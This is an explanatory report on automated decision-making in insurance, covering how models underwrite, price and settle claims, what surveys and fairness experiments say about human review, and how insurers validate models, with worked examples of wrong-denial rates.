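# Human review of automated insurance decisions

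## How insurers automate decisions and where people take part

Insurers decide whether to accept an applicant, what premium to charge, whether a policy covers a burst pipe or a hip operation, and how much to pay for it. They have long used fixed rules and formulas for some of this work. They now also use models that find patterns in past cases, though much more for some decisions than for others.

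An automated decision is a decision about a person's cover, price or claim that a computer system makes or largely determines. Some automated decisions have no human involvement. Others include human review, which means that a person examines an individual case and has the power to change its outcome, not just pass it on.

Insurers' decisions often affect people who did not sign the contract. The policyholder gets the price and the cancellation letter, but a claimant may be a stranger whose parked car the policyholder hit, and the beneficiary of a life policy may never have dealt with the insurer before the death. Doctors request approval for treatment and spend time contesting refusals. Repairers have their estimates cut. Brokers, who arrange insurance for their customers, have to explain refusals they did not make. Supervisors, the public authorities that license and inspect insurers, have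 to judge all these decisions from outside.

### The decisions in the life of a policy

When someone applies for insurance, a model receives the form and any records the insurer adds, such as medical records for life insurance or past claims for car insurance. It accepts the application, refuses it or refers it to an underwriter, the employee who decides which risks to take on. Business insurance involves more paperwork, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants* describes insurers testing software that reads brokers' documents, extracts the features of the risk and flags gaps before a human underwriter decides.

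The pricing model calculates a premium from facts about the person and the thing insured, often by multiplying a base premium by rating factors. For example, a base premium of £400, with a factor of 1.3 for the neighbourhood and 0.9 for a clean record, becomes £468. People usually approve the factors beforehand and don't review individual quotes.

A claims model receives the claim form, photographs or invoices, and the terms of the policy. It returns an assessment of whether the policy covers the loss, and an amount. A denial is a refusal to pay all or part of a claim, and it is a wrong denial if the policy, correctly applied to the facts, covers what the insurer refused. Insurers often also use a fraud model, which compares the claim with patterns in other claims, such as duplicate bills or a clinic's unusual billing, and returns a score or a flag. A flag alone does not decide the claim,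 but it can delay payment and influence what the investigator expects to find.

Health insurers also decide before treatment whether they will cover it, which is called prior authorization. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, distinguishes this from claims review, which usually follows the care. Utilization review is the broader term for assessing, at any stage, whether care is medically necessary. Where insurers use an AI model, it compares the doctor's request and parts of the medical record with the insurer's criteria. Such tools often determine whether the patient meets the requirements and then draft the recommendation and the letter, according to *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026).

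The last type of decision is whether to cancel a policy or refuse to renew it. A model may use missed payments, the claims record or new information about the risk, such as an aerial photograph of a roof, to recommend keeping the customer, raising the price or ending the cover. A cancellation or refusal to renew can surprise customers because they hadn't asked the insurer for anything. Like a denial or a higher price, it is an adverse decision, meaning that the outcome is worse than the customer wanted.

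### Four ways of dividing the work

Suppose a driver makes a small motor claim after scraping her car along a concrete pillar. The repairer estimates £640. Her policy has an excess of £250, the part of any loss that she pays herself, so she expects £390. She sends photographs through her insurer's app. Apps like this have existed for some years. *Three examples of how we’re leveraging the power of AI*, by the German insurer Allianz, describes one that makes a settlement offer as soon as the customer has photographed the damage.

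Suppose the system accepts the damage to the bumper but classes a scratch on the rear door, which accounts for £180 of the estimate, as older damage. The payout would therefore be £210. Suppose also that the system is wrong and the pillar caused both marks.

| Arrangement | What happens to the claim | When a person looks at it |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides alone | It pays £210 and sends a message about the deduction | Only if the driver complains |
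| The system approves alone and passes possible denials to a person | It would have paid £390 at once, but the doubt about the door sends the claim to a handler | Before any reduction |
| The system recommends and a person decides | A handler receives the advice "pay £210, door damage older" and confirms or changes it | On every claim, after the system |
| A person decides and the system checks | A handler studies the photographs and settles on £390; the system flags the door and the handler looks again | On every claim, before the system |

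When the system decides alone, the wrong denial stands unless the driver understands the deduction and thinks £180 worth a complaint. Automatic approval removes most of that danger. The mistakes that the system makes unaided are then payments it should have withheld, and the insurer bears those. Mello and colleagues favour this use in prior authorization, where most requests end in approval anyway: patients with a clear case wait less and reviewers have more time for the hard ones. One American health insurer described its model in just these terms, in the answers collected in NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. The model either approved a request or sent it to a person for normal review, and the insurer did not intend it to deny anything. (The NAIC is the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which American state regulators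 work together.)

The arrangement works only for decisions with a clear yes or no, which excludes pricing, because every quote is a number. It also depends on the routing rule, which sets which cases the system completes and which go to a person. If that rule treats any payment as an approval, the driver gets her £210 without a handler looking at the door.

The other two arrangements can use the same handler and file in a different order, and the order matters. A handler who reads "door damage older" before opening the photographs may well see an old scratch. One who starts with the photographs forms a view first, but the insurer then pays for a full human assessment of every claim. What the system checks for also matters. Allianz says its Insurance Copilot, an assistant for claims staff, helps avoid unnecessary payouts by flagging factors they might miss, while the handler makes the final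 decision. A check aimed only at overpayment would flag £390 but not £210.

### Testing a model and reviewing a case

Model validation and human review are different kinds of checking, though people often confuse them. In model validation, people who did not build the model test it against criteria set in advance and document the testing. This measures how often the model is wrong over many cases, and for whom. In human review, a person checks whether a single result is right for a particular driver.

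Reviewing single files and comparing many claims can each catch errors that the other will probably miss. For example, a model that assesses car damage from photos might tend to mistake reflections on dark paint for old scratches. A handler looking at one file would see a mark that might be old and a modest deduction, and nothing would seem wrong. Only someone who compared thousands of claims by paint colour would notice that owners of black cars kept losing money. KFF cites research on a real case in health care, in which algorithms used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. They greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose costs were often lower because they had less access to care. A reviewer looking at one patient's file would have had little chance of noticing this.

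Even if the paint model works correctly, it will deny a claim if the repairer typed the wrong date and the accident appears to have happened the day before the policy began. Validating the model won't catch this mistake because it is in the claim file, but a handler can clear it up with a quick call to the repairer. Missing facts cause the same trouble in health insurance, where, as Mello and colleagues point out, electronic records often lack information about a patient's social support outside the clinic.

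A model that is right about 98% of claims might pass a demanding test, but it will still get about 2,000 of every 100,000 claims wrong. Validation lets the insurer estimate the number of errors but not identify which claims they affect. Human reviewers can correct some of these errors one at a time, but the corrections don't change the model, so it will make the same mistake on the next similar claim. Someone has to collect the corrections and act on them. This is part of human oversight, the supervision of the system as a whole, which includes monitoring it and having the power to stop it.

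Testing and human review can both miss errors carried over from the insurer's past decisions. If testers treat those decisions as the right answers, a model that repeats past wrong denials will score well. Mello and colleagues warn that AI tools can entrench old mistakes in this way. A reviewer who learned the job from the same decisions may not notice the errors either.

### How widely insurers use these systems

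The fullest American figures come from health insurance. Sixteen states surveyed 93 companies, chosen for their size or market share, and asked for answers by January 2025. NAIC staff reported that 78 of the companies (84%) were using AI or machine learning somewhere in their health business. The definition was broad enough to include generalized linear models, a statistical technique insurers had used for decades, so the 84% may include companies that were not using the newest tools. The answers are almost two years old, and use has very probably grown since.

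*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner (Humphreys, 2025), reports that 92% of health insurers were using AI or machine learning, planning to use it or exploring its use. It compares this with 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers in earlier surveys. The car and home surveys left out generalized linear models, so these numbers are not a reliable way to rank the four lines.

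The same survey is the source of three different percentages for AI in prior authorization: 68% in the NAIC report's summary, 37% in the brief by Mello and colleagues, and 29% in the Humphreys memo. The 68% is the share of insurers in the individual market (policies that people buy for themselves) that used, planned or were exploring AI to approve requests, or 52 of 76. The 37% matches the 34 of 93 insurers that had a system running or expected one within a year. The 29% is the 18 insurers with a system already running, as a share of the 62 that had or planned one. Those 18 are 19% of all 93 insurers, but this figure is also uncertain, because 29 insurers in the individual market alone said in answer to a separate question that they already had AI reviewing requests for approval.

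The gap between approving and denying is much clearer. Only four insurers in the same market had AI in operation to review requests for denial, compared with those 29. Asked what share of their algorithms ran without human intervention, 54 of 84 insurers answered none. That is only partly reassuring, because the share is of algorithms rather than decisions, and one algorithm that handles routine claims can settle more cases in a week than dozens of others in a year. Testing was common, but by Humphreys's figures, 20 of the 84 did not document model validation and 21 did not test outcomes for bias.

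EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or speech. Nearly two-thirds were using it, though most of those were still running trials. About 64% of the reported uses were internal, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports. Of 957 uses, only 84 were agentic, meaning that the software carries out a multi-step task with some independence, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). Mitton and Smith's *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (2026) likewise found limited appetite for letting agents act unsupervised, with human involvement still a core principle. Internal tools can still affect decisions, because if the software omits a line from a medical report, the person who decides the claim may never learn of it.

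### A live system: Project Nemo

Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 for one narrow type of claim, food that spoils when bad weather cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an example in which a woman in Adelaide loses power for 20 hours and claims AUD 250 online. Seven AI agents then process her claim. A planner agent starts the process, and a cyber agent monitors data security. One agent checks that her policy covers spoiled food, another checks that the claim matches a weather event, and another looks for signs of fraud. A payout agent calculates the amount. Finally, an audit agent reviews the process and writes a summary for a human employee, who makes the payment decision.

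Nemo is one of the systems that recommend a decision, and a person makes that decision at the end of the process. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," says Maria Janssen of Allianz Services. A claim reaches this final review in less than five minutes, and the whole process now takes a day or less. It used to take four days or more according to this account, and about seven according to a later one, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

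The employee receives a summary that one of the agents wrote. If the weather agent has missed a local storm, the summary will presumably report no matching event, and the employee has to look beyond the summary to find the mistake. Mello and colleagues raise the same concern about health insurance, where a summary can suggest the "right" answer before the reviewer has looked at the evidence. As safeguards, Allianz sends possible rejections to experienced claims handlers, trains employees to challenge the recommendations, and has managers compare the system's outputs with actual outcomes. But neither account includes the time employees spend on a claim or the override rate (the share of recommendations they change), and without those figures it is hard to tell how much the employee's review adds.

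Allianz divides the work differently for pet insurance in Germany. There the system reads the vet's invoice, checks it against the policy and pays, sending cases to staff when it is uncertain. In 2025 it handled 49.7% of claims with no person involved. Employees check samples, and a person takes over if the customer complains, according to Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers* (2026). Neither account makes clear whether the system may also refuse a pet claim by itself. Allianz uses the phrase "human in the loop" for both systems, although in Australia a person decides every payment and in Germany a person may never see about half of the claims.

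## Why policyholders and others expect a tested model and an answerable person

When a computer refuses a claim, the claimant may want to know whether anyone tested the model and who will answer for the decision. These requests are separate, because an insurer could test its model thoroughly and still give the customer nobody to talk to, or give every customer a named handler who trusts an untested model. Some arguments for these requests make a good case for testing but a weak one for human review, and others do the reverse.

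### Paying first and depending on the insurer later

A policyholder pays now for a promise that the insurer will interpret later, after a fire or an illness, when she can no longer buy cover for that loss from anyone else. The insurer saves money on every valid claim it doesn't pay. In *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, the American law professor Schwarcz (2026) calls the result under ordinary contract law a "one-sided gamble", because the insurer keeps the money if the policyholder gives up and generally pays only what it already owed if she sues and wins. Suppose a model wrongly withholds £180 for a scratched door from each of 1,000 drivers, and 50 of them complain and are paid. The insurer pays out £9,000 and keeps £171,000, even if nobody there meant to underpay.

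This problem is much older than AI. It is a good reason to want someone who can make the insurer correct its mistakes, but a weaker reason to want a human claims handler, who works for the insurer and may have targets to meet.

Schwarcz doubts that the threat of losing customers to competitors will stop insurers from refusing valid claims. People choosing a policy know very little about how insurers handle claims, or how much of the work they leave to AI, and future claims are hard to imagine. Schwarcz also points out that no insurer seems to advertise cheaper cover in return for fully automated claims decisions. Perhaps insurers don't expect customers to like the offer.

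### A model the customer cannot inspect

Machine-learning models can be hard to interpret even for the companies that use them, and insurers usually keep their design secret. A claimant often can't find out whether any person considered her claim, as Schwarcz notes, so she has little information for deciding whether to contest the result.

Customers can't look inside a model, but nobody can inspect a claims handler's mind either, and a handler may give reasons that they thought of only after deciding. The model is easier to examine in one respect, because a tester can run it again on the same facts, or change one fact and see whether the answer changes. This doesn't work with a handler who remembers the first attempt. The customer's inability to look inside the model is therefore mainly a reason to have someone competent examine it for her, as engineers inspect lifts for passengers.

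But a good inspection report would not tell the driver why she lost her £180, even if it showed that the model had judged thousands of other doors correctly. Commain's *BETTER FINANCE responds to EIOPA's Public Consultation*, written for a European federation of investors and users of financial services, separates three things that an insurer might explain: how it chooses, tests and monitors its models, how a model produces its outputs, and why it produced a particular output. The driver needs the third explanation, which would tell her why the model classed her scratch as old.

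### Harm that later payment does not undo

A patient who waits three months for an operation may suffer harm that no payment will repair, whereas getting her £180 three months late is an annoyance for the driver. In a January 2026 poll of 1,426 American adults, 47% of those with insurance said that an insurer had denied or delayed a service, treatment or medication in the past two years (KFF, 2026). Of those affected, one in three reported a major negative impact on their mental health, one in three on their finances, and one in four on their physical health.

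In an American Medical Association survey of 1,000 practising physicians, 26% said that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event, such as hospitalization, permanent impairment or death. Nearly four in five said that patients abandon treatment because of authorization difficulties.

Neither survey separates wrong denials from correct ones, or decisions by AI from decisions by people, and the AMA campaigns for limits on prior authorization. The figures therefore can't show how much harm human review would prevent. They do show that an appeal is a poor substitute for getting the decision right, because a patient who has given up on a treatment gains little from winning an appeal a year later.

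But delay also does harm, and having a person check every request causes some of that harm. The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to have a person review a request before the insurer denies it, and equally a reason to approve clear cases automatically and immediately. This risk matters much more in health insurance than in most claims for dented cars.

### One error repeated in thousands of cases

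A careless handler affects only the claims they decide. Suppose that in 4% of motor claims a reflection on dark paint looks like an old scratch. A handler who always mistakes the reflection for a scratch, and who decides 2,000 claims a year, will wrong 80 drivers. A model with the same weakness that decides all 100,000 of the insurer's claims will wrong 4,000. Insurers often buy such tools from outside vendors, so the same error could occur at several companies at once.

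On the other hand, someone can find the pattern in 4,000 similar deductions, and correcting the model once protects every later customer. Fifty handlers may each make a different kind of mistake, and their manager would have to find and correct every one. Human organizations can also repeat an error on a large scale, for example when a training manual misstates a policy term. A shared error may also be easier for the people it harmed to challenge in court. Schwarcz observes that whether an insurer sent a whole category of claims through an algorithm is a question common to every claimant in that category, which makes it easier for them to sue as a group.

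All of this favours testing and monitoring, and does little for human review of single files.

### Procedural justice and the essay on bad faith

The case for letting customers deal with a person comes mainly from research on procedural justice, which studies how people judge the fairness of a process apart from its result. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they think the process was fair. Researchers have since found the same effect in courts, workplaces, schools and encounters with the police. When people judge whether a process is fair, they look for a chance to tell their side, respect, neutrality, and a decision-maker whose motives they can trust.

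Researchers first thought people care about procedure because fair procedures tend to produce fair results. Most now think people also see the way they are treated as a sign of their standing in the community. If so, someone can feel insulted by how a decision was made even when the decision is correct.

American courts let policyholders sue for bad faith when an insurer handles a claim unreasonably, but in most states the policyholder must at least show that the insurer got the coverage decision wrong. Schwarcz argues that a denial without meaningful human review injures claimants even when it is right, because the insurer promised to help them in a bad moment and then didn't think their loss worth a person's attention or have anyone listen to them. Schwarcz wants courts to give much more weight to a lack of human review, and to treat heavily automated denials as strong evidence of "procedural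 bad faith", meaning unfairness in how the insurer handled the claim and not only in its final answer.

Schwarcz acknowledges that AI may often be more reliable than people at applying policy terms or spotting fraud, so requiring human review could make claims handling less accurate while making it seem more legitimate to customers. It could also raise premiums. But Schwarcz argues that fairer treatment and public trust may justify these drawbacks, and that insurers could keep much of the savings from automation by automating full payments and leaving denials and reductions to people. The American insurer Lemonade, which reportedly works this way, said that about 55% of its claims approvals were fully automated by the end of 2025.

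A sceptic might also say that machines will come to satisfy the wish to be heard, since many people already confide in chatbots. Schwarcz cites Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), who found that AI can help people feel heard, though less so when they know it is AI. The essay's answer is that a person who takes advice from a chatbot remains in charge of her own life, whereas an insurer that decides her claim has power over her. This is true, but it seems to explain why a claimant needs protection better than it explains why a human must provide it. The underlying research also comes largely from courts, police work and other settings where people may expect more personal attention than they do from an insurer, particularly over a minor claim.

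### What people want, according to surveys

Many of the polls cited in this debate did not ask about human review. A December 2025 Fox News poll, reported in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, found that 63% of American voters were very or extremely concerned about AI in general. KFF (2025) asked 1,283 American adults about delays and denials by health insurers, without distinguishing human from automated decisions, and 73% called them a major problem. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance research body, found that over 40% of the customers it surveyed were concerned about the accuracy of generative AI.

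The European figures are also indirect. EIOPA's *Eurobarometer 2025* (2025) put trust in insurers to ensure a good outcome at 53%. *One in four consumers unconvinced by insurers' use of AI* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that only 30% of consumers would trust AI recommendations when choosing insurance or pension products, but choosing a policy differs from having a claim refused. A person could express worry in answer to all these questions and still be content with a well-tested machine.

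Four surveys are more directly relevant: KPMG (2026), Guidewire's *European Insurance Consumer Survey 2026* (2026), Deloitte's *AI in insurance* (2026) and Insurity's *Consumer Support for AI in P&C Insurance Nearly Doubles in 2026* (2026). KPMG and Deloitte are consultancies, and Guidewire and Insurity sell software to insurers, so all four companies have a commercial interest in the subject.

| Survey | People asked | Question or statement, in substance | Result |
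|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 2,000 UK adults, March 2026 | Humans should primarily handle claims | 64% agreed |
| KPMG | The same | A fully automated claims process in return for lower premiums | 36% would accept it |
| Guidewire | 4,004 recent insurance customers in the UK, France, Germany and Spain, January 2026 | AI decides a claim and its value without a human | 47% uncomfortable |
| Guidewire | The same | AI works out the price without a human | 40% uncomfortable, 34% comfortable |
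| Deloitte | 1,291 insured people in Switzerland, 2026 | A human should ultimately make important decisions | 86% agreed |
| Deloitte | The same | Human review in critical cases, as a condition for accepting AI | 73% supported it |
| Insurity | US consumers, 2026 | AI cancels or renews a policy | 16% comfortable |

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Deloitte's survey, 86% of respondents agreed that humans should make important decisions, but agreeing involved no trade-off. When KPMG mentioned lower premiums, more than a third of people accepted a claims process with no human involvement. KPMG also found that two-thirds of people aged 18 to 24 said they would pay more for a policy that guaranteed greater human involvement, compared with 31% of those over 65, though people may be less willing to pay at renewal than they say in a survey.

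Young people are the keenest on human involvement, yet Guidewire found that nearly half of customers under 35 were comfortable with claims processing without any. Both may be true, because someone can be happy for a machine to pay her claim and still want a person to call if it is denied.

Guidewire's figures also help to separate a wish for human review from unease about AI. The share of customers who had never used AI fell from 28% to 21% in a year. Over the same year, the share who said that being able to refer a disputed decision to a human would give them confidence barely moved, from 40% to 39%. Among people who used AI tools once to a few times a week it was 47%. If the wish came only from unfamiliarity, it should have been weaker among these people. (Guidewire calls referral to a human the number one choice. The shares for this, an explanation, an independent regulator and "nothing"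 add up to 115%, so people could probably pick more than one, and the 39% is best read as the most popular answer.)

People's acceptance of AI also depends on the decision. In Switzerland, 61% rejected AI accepting or refusing applications, but 41% rejected AI-led risk classification and pricing, and 57% accepted AI that flags suspicious claims for a closer look. Among Insurity's American respondents, 46% would let AI generate a quote, nearly three times the share who were comfortable with it cancelling or renewing a policy. People seem to resist AI more the closer its decision comes to refusing or withdrawing cover.

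The surveys leave unclear what people mean by human involvement. Nine in ten of KPMG's respondents said that human interaction was important in claims handling, but a call handler with no power to change the decision would also provide interaction. Six in ten doctors in the AMA's survey were concerned that AI might increase denials, similar to the 61% in an earlier AMA survey described by Lubell (2025) in *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials*. Doctors also had a more specific complaint about who reviews medical denials, with only 24% saying that appropriately qualified clinicians consistently did so. A surgeon may see little benefit in a review by someone who does not know the operation.

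### Experiments on fairness

Surveys ask people what they want in general. Experiments can vary one feature of a decision and see whether people's judgement of it changes.

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Reuben Binns and colleagues asked people to imagine algorithmic decisions about someone's life. In one scenario, a car insurer set each customer's price using a sensor that recorded their driving. Participants rated their agreement with five statements about matters such as whether they understood the decision, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome. They judged the algorithm by much the same standards people apply to human decision-makers, and some objected to the indignity of being treated as a statistic. The style of explanation mattered mainly when people could compare several styles, so the study identified no single best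 way to explain a decision.

The study did not compare the algorithm with a human insurer, so it doesn't show which people would have thought fairer. The researchers also dropped questions about whether people could express their views, because respondents found them hard to interpret when a computer made the decision. The omission is understandable, but the case for a human hearing depends most on this part of procedural justice.

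In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee compared people's views of decisions made by managers and by algorithms. People thought the two equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling shifts, but thought the algorithm less fair for tasks that seemed to need human judgement, such as hiring. If the same holds for insurance, customers should mind an automated quote less than an automated refusal of a complicated claim, and surveys suggest that they do.

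The closest parallel to a disputed claim is a court case. Schwarcz cites an experiment by Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in which people found judges' decisions less legitimate, fair and trustworthy as AI played a larger part in them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), also found that people rated human judges as fairer than AI judges. But the gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the person a hearing and reached its decision in a way people could understand. In some conditions, an AI judge with these features seemed no less fair than a human judge without them. This weighs against the view that only a human can provide a fair process, but it offers little support to insurers whose systems provide neither a hearing nor an explanation.

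Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), found that people making estimates and forecasts relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people tend to abandon algorithms after seeing them make a mistake, even when the algorithm is the better forecaster. The two results are fairly compatible, and they suggest why insurers and claimants see automated decisions so differently. Most customers encounter the system when it quotes a price or pays a claim and have no reason to doubt it, but a claimant who was wrongly denied has seen it make a mistake.

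Nearly all of these participants judged imaginary cases, advice or forecasts rather than losses of their own. Someone whose kitchen has burned down may care more about being heard than they did, or may care only about the money.

### Huq's case for a well-tested machine

Human reviewers often make mistakes too. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) reports that, even before insurers adopted AI, 82% of appealed prior authorization denials by Medicare Advantage plans (private health plans for people in America's public programme for older and disabled people) were overturned. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong must be lower, but the figure still reflects poorly on how insurers made decisions before AI.

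The legal scholar Aziz Huq draws a broader conclusion in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq, who writes mainly about government decisions, considers accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for individual treatment, and effects on other people, and finds that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would cover discrimination, privacy and due process as well as accuracy. In the ordinary statistical sense, a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. For example, about nine in ten of the claims it gives a 90% chance of being valid should turn out to be valid.

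The argument is strong when applied to insurance. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1% of valid claims and human handlers wrongly refuse 3%. Out of 10,000 people with valid claims, the model would turn away 100 and the handlers 300. A right to a human decision, though meant to protect claimants, would then cause 200 more of them to be wrongly refused.

One reply is that good calibration doesn't help the 100, who still need someone to find out what went wrong and change the result. Another is that an insurer, unlike the public bodies Huq mostly has in mind, gains directly from wrong denials. A model could pass a test of overall accuracy while making most of its mistakes in the insurer's favour, so the test would have to count wrong denials separately, and someone outside the company would have to see the results. Michelle Mello, whose research the Stanford article describes, says that insurers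 complain of unfair criticism but "haven't shared the information that would validate their claims" about the benefits of AI.

Insurers could combine the two rights by letting a tested model approve claims and having a person decide any claim the model would refuse. This meets Huq's objection only if the reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce, which is far from certain. Schwarcz concedes, citing a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, that people working with AI often do worse than AI alone because they discount correct advice.

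### What doctors, consumer groups, actuaries, supervisors and insurers ask for

Under the AI principles that American insurance supervisors adopted through the NAIC in 2020, consumers and regulators should have a way to inquire about, review and seek recourse for AI-driven insurance decisions, with an easily understood account of the factors behind them. The principles are guidance without legal force, and they do not promise a human decision. The July 2020 draft called for monitoring that could be "human or otherwise" and for human intervention "when appropriate". NAIC's *Comments Artificial Intelligence (AI) Principles* (2020) contains comments on that draft from industry and consumer groups.

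In those comments, the parties disagreed widely about what it means to answer for a decision. Under the draft, an insurer that had not been negligent needed only to correct a result that broke the rules. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association wanted to limit insurers' duty to correction unless the negligence was "willful and wanton". It also asked for a statement that the principles did not encourage liability for individual employees. The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, wanted to delete the limit and add a duty to compensate people for harm. Neither side proposed that the claims handler should pay for the model's errors. The debate was mostly about the company's responsibility, although a customer who asks for a responsible person probably means a human being.

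European consumer advocates also insist that the company is responsible. Commain says the insurer must remain liable to the customer even if it bought the system from someone else. The insurer should tell customers that it used AI and give them a way to seek redress. If it can't explain how a model reached its output, it should also remain able to have people process the same data and compare the results. Human review would then test the model as well as serve the customer.

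Actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance risks, put more weight on the system as a whole. The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE), in *EIOPA Consultation*, strongly supports keeping a human in the loop so that people can understand and challenge automated decisions. It also wants tests for unfair outcomes before and after modelling, checks for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change), and boards with the skills to question what they approve. Its members would favour a clearer position from EIOPA on models that no one can fully explain, possibly including limits on their use for high-stakes decisions. The AAE is less strict than EIOPA about training data. EIOPA proposed in its draft that the data be free of bias, and the AAE thought it more realistic to require reasonable steps to find and reduce bias.

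Insurers' associations accept much of this in principle but resist new rules to enforce it. The Global Federation of Insurance Associations (GFIA) supports telling people when and why insurers use AI, but warns that requiring explanations could hinder new applications, use up disproportionate resources and expose trade secrets. American health insurers make a similar complaint about state laws. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans told KFF Health News that dealing with a patchwork of rules takes time away from getting patients the right care. But the AMA supports state rules that demand more accountability and transparency from insurers that use AI to review requests.

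Doctors and health insurers already agree, at least on paper, that a licensed and qualified clinician should review every denial on medical grounds. About 60 insurers committed to this in June 2025 as part of a public pledge to improve prior authorization. Only a third of the physicians in the AMA's survey expected the pledge as a whole to make a meaningful difference.

GFIA answers most of these demands by saying that insurers have long managed complicated models and apply the same controls to AI. This is plausible for pricing, where actuaries have decades of practice. It is harder to accept that it holds for every newer use, since some of the American health insurers in the Humphreys memo did not document model validation.

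## How a model is tested before it decides real cases

Model validation should give an insurer written evidence that a model is good enough for a particular job. Insurers have no single rulebook for producing that evidence, but three international bodies published guidance in 2025 and agree on most of the steps.

The most detailed advice comes from the International Actuarial Association (IAA), the worldwide body for national associations of actuaries. Its *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) covers the tests, its *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2025) covers who should validate and approve a model, and its *Documentation of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) covers the records. All three papers are educational, and nobody has to follow them. The IAA also writes model standards for actuaries, including one on validation, but these bind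 actuaries only where a national standard-setter has adopted them.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) has members from more than 200 jurisdictions. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) advises supervisors on how to apply existing principles and adds no requirements. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) also addresses supervisors and adds no rules, but it interprets European insurance laws that insurers must already obey. The Opinion does not cover uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, including pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, which have their own requirements.

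Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade body, questioned whether the draft Opinion added nothing new, citing its annex on record-keeping. The final version describes the annex as illustrative, and AAE (2025) welcomed that description. Supervisors may still use the annex's list to decide what to ask for, and EIOPA plans to look at their practices two years after publication.

Insurers therefore largely design their own tests. A thorough validation has ten steps.

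| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| State the purpose and pass criteria | The decision, the people it affects and the harm from each kind of error | A written limit for each kind of error |
| Assemble test data | Past claims, with the right answer for each | A test set that resembles the claims the model will receive |
| Test on unseen and later claims | Claims that developers kept out of training, including the newest | Error rates on new cases |
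| Test rare and boundary cases | Unusual, extreme and faulty claims | A list of situations the model should not handle |
| Compare groups | The test results, divided by age, area and so on | Error rates for each group |
| Run the model silently | Live claims, which people decide without seeing the model's answer | Disagreements to investigate |
| Validate independently | The model, its data and the developers' results | A report listing faults to correct |
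| Approve | The validators' report | A signed decision, with any conditions |
| Monitor | Live results, complaints and sample checks | Alerts when performance changes |
| Retest after a change | The new version and a fixed set of test claims | A comparison with the old version |

### Purpose and pass criteria

Suppose an insurer wants a model to decide motor claims and tests it on 100,000 of them. The policy covers 90,000 of these claims but not the other 10,000. The model denies 2% of the covered claims and 90% of the others.

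| | Model pays | Model denies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payable claims | 88,200 | 1,800 | 90,000 |
| Claims that are not payable | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 89,200 | 10,800 | 100,000 |

The model decides 97,200 of 100,000 claims correctly, so it is 97.2% accurate. It wrongly denies only 2% of valid claims, but there are so many valid claims that these errors make up 1,800 of its 10,800 denials. On average, a customer who receives a denial letter has a one-in-six chance that it is wrong.

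The proportion of denials that are wrong also depends on how many of the claims are payable. If only 5,000 of the 100,000 were not payable, the same model would wrongly deny 1,900 claims and correctly deny 4,500, so nearly 30% of its denials would be wrong.

Accuracy also gives wrongful denials and wrongful payments the same weight. A program that paid every claim would be 90% accurate, though it would wrongly pay 10,000 claims. The IAA's testing paper suggests more informative measures, including precision and recall. Precision is the share of denials that are correct (83% here), and recall is the share of non-payable claims that the model denies (90%).

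A useful pass criterion would limit wrong denials directly. If the insurer allowed at most one denial in 20 to be wrong, a model that correctly denied 9,000 invalid claims could wrongly deny only about 470 people, rather than 1,800. The criterion should also count partial refusals. Otherwise, the test would treat the decision to pay the driver £210 of the £390 she was owed as correct.

The IAIS suggests accepting fewer errors when they directly affect policyholders, and defining the expected outcomes before seeing the results. Otherwise, a team that sees a score of 97.2% can easily convince itself that its target was always 97%. But none of the three bodies sets a maximum rate of wrong denials, so a poor model can pass if its owner sets an easy test.

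The guidance also lets insurers match the amount of testing to the risk. The IAA expects the standard for a model that informs an underwriter to differ from that for one that decides alone. Lighter testing is reasonable if the underwriter catches many of the model's mistakes, but an insurer would need to measure that first.

### Test data and the right answers

The test claims should resemble the claims the model will decide. The IAA describes stratified sampling, in which testers divide the data into groups and draw from each in proportion to its size. This keeps the sample realistic, but it can leave very few cases from small groups. In a sample of 2,000 claims, a group that makes up 1% of customers would contribute about 20, and one more wrong denial would raise its error rate by about five percentage points.

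Testers can include extra cases from small groups or with rare outcomes, but they then have to adjust the results. Suppose they test the example model on 5,000 payable claims and 5,000 others. It would wrongly deny 100 and correctly deny 4,500. One in 46 denials in the test would be wrong, compared with one in six when the same model is in normal use.

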